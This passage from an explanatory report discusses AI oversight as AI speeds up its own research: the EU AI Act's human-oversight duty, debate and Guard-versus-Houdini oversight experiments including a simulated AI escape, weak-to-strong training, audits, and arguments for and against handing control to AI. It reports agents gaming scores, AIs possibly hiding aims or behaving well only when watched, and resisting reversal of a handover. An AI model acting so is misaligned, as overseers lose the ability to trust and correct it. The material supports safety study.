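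This doesn't mean that people had stopped managing Anthropic's research by 10 November. The company reported at about the same time that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. But it warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where no group of people could easily understand or control them. The threshold gives an official date for the acceleration, but nobody has set a comparable date for the loss of visibility.

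### Lines around arrangements, and a duty in law

A rule can also apply to how a company arranges its work instead of how fast it progresses. Jackson takes this approach in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. She asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

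A change in working arrangements is easier to date than a change in an AI's abilities. A rule might require extra safeguards whenever an AI both chooses the changes to its successor and starts the training run without a person's approval. An inspector could find the first time this happened, to the minute, in the company's logs. But the company could avoid the safeguards by having one employee approve every run without reading the plans. The logs would then show human approval for every run, even as the decisions passed to the AI.

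Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this weakness by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

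The starting date of this duty is a convention that lawmakers can change. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to as late as December 2027. The duty also leaves out AI research, where human management may end first. The Act lists hiring, border control and deciding who gets credit as high-risk uses, but not AI research, and it exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

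Where the duty applies, somebody will have to decide what "effectively" means. The bank's system in the earlier example would probably count as high-risk if the loans went to individuals. The bank manager kept the same job title and the same power to refuse loans, but caught a smaller share of the bad ones each year. A court that required the manager to catch half of the bad loans would find that effective oversight ended after the second year, while a court that required only a fifth would put the end a year later.

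## Whether oversight can keep pace, and when handing over is defended

A court can measure how many bad loans a manager catches only because somebody knows which loans were bad. When an AI is more capable than its overseers, nobody may know. Oversight may still be possible, since people often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A mathematician may need only a day to check a proof that took a colleague years to find. But patients usually can't tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation, even when the surgeon explains the choice clearly.

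Scalable oversight refers to methods in which AI helps people judge AI more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. The evidence so far comes from experiments.

### Debates before a human judge

In one method, called debate, two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. About half of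 the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

The human judges chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, the judges did no better than before. Groups whose votes the researchers weighted did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped, but accuracy was still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining many such judgments can still be useful if the judges' errors are independent. A majority of 101 independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would be right about 94% of the time. Adding judges would help much less if they all read the same misleading argument, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

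Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that automated the judging to save time could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer falls further behind. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to escape detection or control. Each model plays both roles and gets a separate rating for each on the Elo scale used in chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then:

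**Chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))**

Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, which they estimate from its rating on a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

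Whether oversight gets easier or harder as AI improves depends on whether the overseer's performance rises faster than that of the AI being overseen. In a debate game, stronger models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters, which favours the overseer. In a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it, the hiding side gained more from general ability, but mainly because more of the altered programs worked. Among working programs, those from stronger models were no harder to catch.

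A developer could also cross a large gap in stages. People would trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then that one to oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 600 points, assuming that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability.

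| Number of stages | Success if the Guard has a 600-point advantage between equally able models | Success if equally able models are evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 72% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.8% |

Adding stages of oversight helps considerably when the task favours the overseer, until the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps. When the task favours neither side, adding stages makes oversight worse.

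For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages, Engels and colleagues estimate these chances of success:

- 51.7% in debate
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer
- 10.0% in the game with flawed programs
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company.

The chances generally fall as the gap widens. The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time. The games are simple and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, so these figures don't estimate the chance of controlling a real system. The more general lesson is that developers should look for forms of oversight in which ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

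The same paper gives a formula for how long control would last if every new generation brought a fixed risk of losing it permanently. At 5% per generation, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 13.5 generations. That is about 13.5 years at one generation a year, or 13.5 months at one a month. Faster progress therefore shortens the period of control even if oversight is equally good at every step.

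### When a weak teacher trains a strong student

Oversight also happens during training, when people's judgements teach a model how to behave. A model more capable than its teachers might learn what they meant, or it might learn their mistakes. Researchers study this by having a weak AI train a stronger one. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% on a test and the strong student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that scores 70% after training with the weak teacher has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

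Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an attempt to have AI improve these methods. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Their work took five days and 800 cumulative hours, and cost about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' student would score 64.6% and Claude's student 79.4%.

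The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on programming tasks, which they had not seen while developing it. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made the programming results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment. The method gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they applied it poorly, so the result is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale.

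A more basic limitation is that the agents could submit unlimited attempts and receive a score based on the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had to find and disqualify those entries.

A later experiment gives better evidence about larger models. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But these scores cover only problems that already had a test, and Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements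 would survive extensive further training.

### Research without a score

Much of the research needed to make AI safe doesn't produce a score at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number-go-up" research** succeeds if a clear measure improves, such as the speed of a program.
- **Normal science** produces experiments, predictions and proofs that other researchers can check.
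- **Conceptual research** offers no decisive experiment or proof, so people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples.

Research that makes AI more capable involves a great deal of normal science. So does alignment research, which tries to give AI the aims its developers intend, but it also involves important conceptual questions, such as whether a training method that works on present models would still work on a superintelligence. People have a poor record of reaching agreement on questions like this, so they might not recognise a good answer from an AI. AI could therefore speed up work on capability while the safety work that depends on conceptual judgement falls behind.

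Carlsmith still thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. People can evaluate both an answer and the AI that produced it. If an AI does careful, honest work on many questions that people can check, that is some evidence about its work on questions they can't. Developers could also automate the experimental research first and use it to build better tools for evaluating the rest of the research. The plan could fail if an AI deliberately behaved well only where people could check, or if companies didn't allow enough time for the work.

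Carlsmith adds that an AI could do alignment research as well as the best human experts without ending human oversight. People could let it work at its own pace and intervene only when they found a problem.

### Why human review becomes the slow step

People may run out of time to check AI's work well before the work becomes too difficult for them to check. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen in AI research because the steps that AI hasn't sped up limit the pace of the whole project, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If review takes 20 of a project's 100 hours and AI does the other 80 hours of writing instantly, the project is only five times as fast. To go any faster, a company would have to review less or let AI do the reviewing.

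Anthropic reports that its growing output of code has already had this effect. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Better code might need fewer comments, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful. But the paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

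One response is to use human attention more selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that humans make decisions at fixed points in a long chain of AI work, chosen by how risky and how reversible the next action is. Agents that have proved reliable would need fewer approvals.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people as well. Independent auditors would pick pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood the work well enough, its development would stop until somebody did. Repeated failures would lead to stricter penalties.

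Such audits would detect widespread gaps in understanding more easily than rare ones. If 10% of a company's projects are ones that nobody understands, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 88% of the time. If the share is 1%, the chance is only 18%. Auditors would therefore need to choose the most consequential projects instead of sampling purely at random.

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several oversight practices. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that recent models were becoming harder to monitor.

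### The case for handing over deliberately

Human approval gives false reassurance once people can no longer judge what they approve. Some safety researchers therefore want developers to plan the handover to AI, which they call "passing the buck", instead of letting it happen unplanned.

On this view, handing a particular task to AI is safer than keeping people in charge if two conditions hold:

1. **Ability:** the AIs are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires, including judgement and reliability.
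2. **Trust:** the AIs are about as safe as they appear, and will remain at least as safe as the people for as long as the task lasts.

The AIs don't have to be perfect, because the standard is human staff, who also make mistakes and have mixed motives. Developers could test an AI's ability by removing a year of safety research from its training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Trust is harder to establish, but developers might combine evidence that the AIs aren't hiding their aims with arrangements in which AIs check one another and have reasons to report misconduct. They could also have closely supervised AIs study whether a handover is safe, until further human work on the question seemed unlikely to change the answer.

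In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people should hand safety research and strategy over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires. Less capable AIs are less likely to be plotting against people and are easier to oversee and control. They could still be very productive, since AIs no more capable than the best human experts might work more than thirty times as fast. Their first job would be to make their successors safer and to decide whether to build more capable AIs at all.

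This plan relies on each generation making the next one more trustworthy as well as more capable. If the safety work takes as much effort as the capability work, an advance that would have taken a company three months takes six. The company then needs a three-month lead over less careful rivals, or some way to slow them down. Greenblatt guesses that AIs that start out trustworthy enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. He also warns that a rushed handover would be extremely risky, and he would much prefer more time.

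A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes a more ambitious case in a guest post for Forethought's newsletter. The post argues that AIs could eventually make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. People would still have to check six things first: that the AIs

- have no hidden plans to seize power
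- are good at moral philosophy
- will revise their values for good reasons
- have otherwise stable preferences
- are intelligent enough for the decisions in question
- have done well at less important decisions, such as running a company.

Speed is the most convincing of the three advantages, because some dangers might develop faster than people could meet to discuss them. The evidence for greater virtue is much weaker. The post says that AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, but companies train them to seem that way, and a pleasant answer in a chat is little evidence of how an AI would use political power.

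The two proposals also conflict over who should make the final decisions. Greenblatt wants the AIs to remain open to correction by people, who would make the long-term decisions about what kind of future they want. Bentham's Bulldog would let AIs make most high-stakes decisions even if their moral conclusions differed from those of most people.

### The case against

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that AI companies are heading for a handover that the public doesn't know about. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. After such a change, Piper writes, human researchers would read an AI-written report on the next generation of models, and the following report would arrive almost before they had finished. Two years of work might take two weeks, but the people in charge would know this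 only from a summary by an AI they weren't sure they could trust.

Piper thinks people would try to stop these plans if they understood them, and wants governments to regulate the companies. This objection would apply even if the AIs were safe, because a company's judgement that its AIs make better decisions doesn't give it the public's permission to put them in charge.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, takes a similar position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is a higher standard than the two conditions for passing the buck, because a single company could decide for itself that it had met those.

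Supporters of a handover may agree that more time would be better, but they doubt that people will get it. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it also notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company that expects its rivals to continue may see a hurried handover as the least bad option. If every company reasons this way, together they could create the emergency that each uses to justify rushing.

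### Taking decisions back

A handover would be less dangerous if people could reverse it. AIs might manage a period of rapid change and then return the decisions to people. They might even slow the change by negotiating agreements that people had failed to reach. This would work only if people had the authority to take decisions back, the AIs complied, and people still had enough skill to do the work.

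The ability to reverse a handover protects people much better against an AI that makes poor decisions than against a hostile one. People can replace an AI that decides badly but remains obedient, whereas one that has been hiding different aims is least likely to allow a reversal when people most want it.

People could lose their skill at judging difficult decisions even if the AIs always obeyed. They learn this skill partly by making similar decisions themselves, and reviewing an AI's proposals gives them less practice than working out a plan and carrying it through. Organisations also have the strongest reason to hand over the most expensive decisions first, and these may be the ones that taught their staff the most. While the AIs perform well, paying to keep people in practice looks like a waste.

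Suppose 100 people could run a research programme unaided at the handover, and each year 15% of those remaining retire or lose the skill. If nobody replaces them, 44 are left after five years and 20 after ten. By then the programme would probably have grown far beyond what the original 100 could manage.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, in which people already let others decide for them. But voters can remove a government at the next election because other people are ready to take its place. After a long handover, the only replacement for one group of AIs might be another group of AIs. To avoid this, organisations would have to keep training people to do the work and regularly let them run real projects without AI.

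### Findings that would favour each side

Better oversight would support both sides of this argument. If weaker overseers reliably caught faults in stronger AIs, developers would know more about the systems they proposed to trust, but they would also have less need to give up control. The findings in the table would better distinguish between the two positions.

| Question | Would favour handing over | Would favour keeping people in charge |
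|---|---|---|
| Do people catch planted faults that AI reviewers miss? | Almost never, in repeated tests | Regularly, including serious ones |
| Do AIs behave as well when they see no sign of a test? | Yes, across several generations | No, or nobody can tell |
| Can AIs do good conceptual safety research? | They rediscover results that developers withheld from them | They persuade experts of conclusions that later prove wrong |
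| Can staff take over again in a drill? | Yes, quickly and at a tolerable cost | No, so a handover would be practically permanent |
| Can countries verify a slowdown? | No, and less careful developers are close behind | Yes, so people can take more time |

The first of these tests is fairly easy to run. A company could plant 100 faults in its research code and have AI reviewers search for them. If the AIs found 90 and people then found 4 of the remaining 10, human review would still be worth having. If people repeatedly found none of the faults the AIs missed, human review would delay the work without making it detectably safer.

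That result would justify handing over the search for faults, but not necessarily control of the company's research. An AI can be an excellent reviewer and still have aims that nobody has discovered. The second test addresses this more directly, but as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, no trial gives an AI the power it would have after a real handover. Small, reversible handovers provide some of the missing evidence, and more of it if AI progresses slowly enough for people to study each one before making the next.
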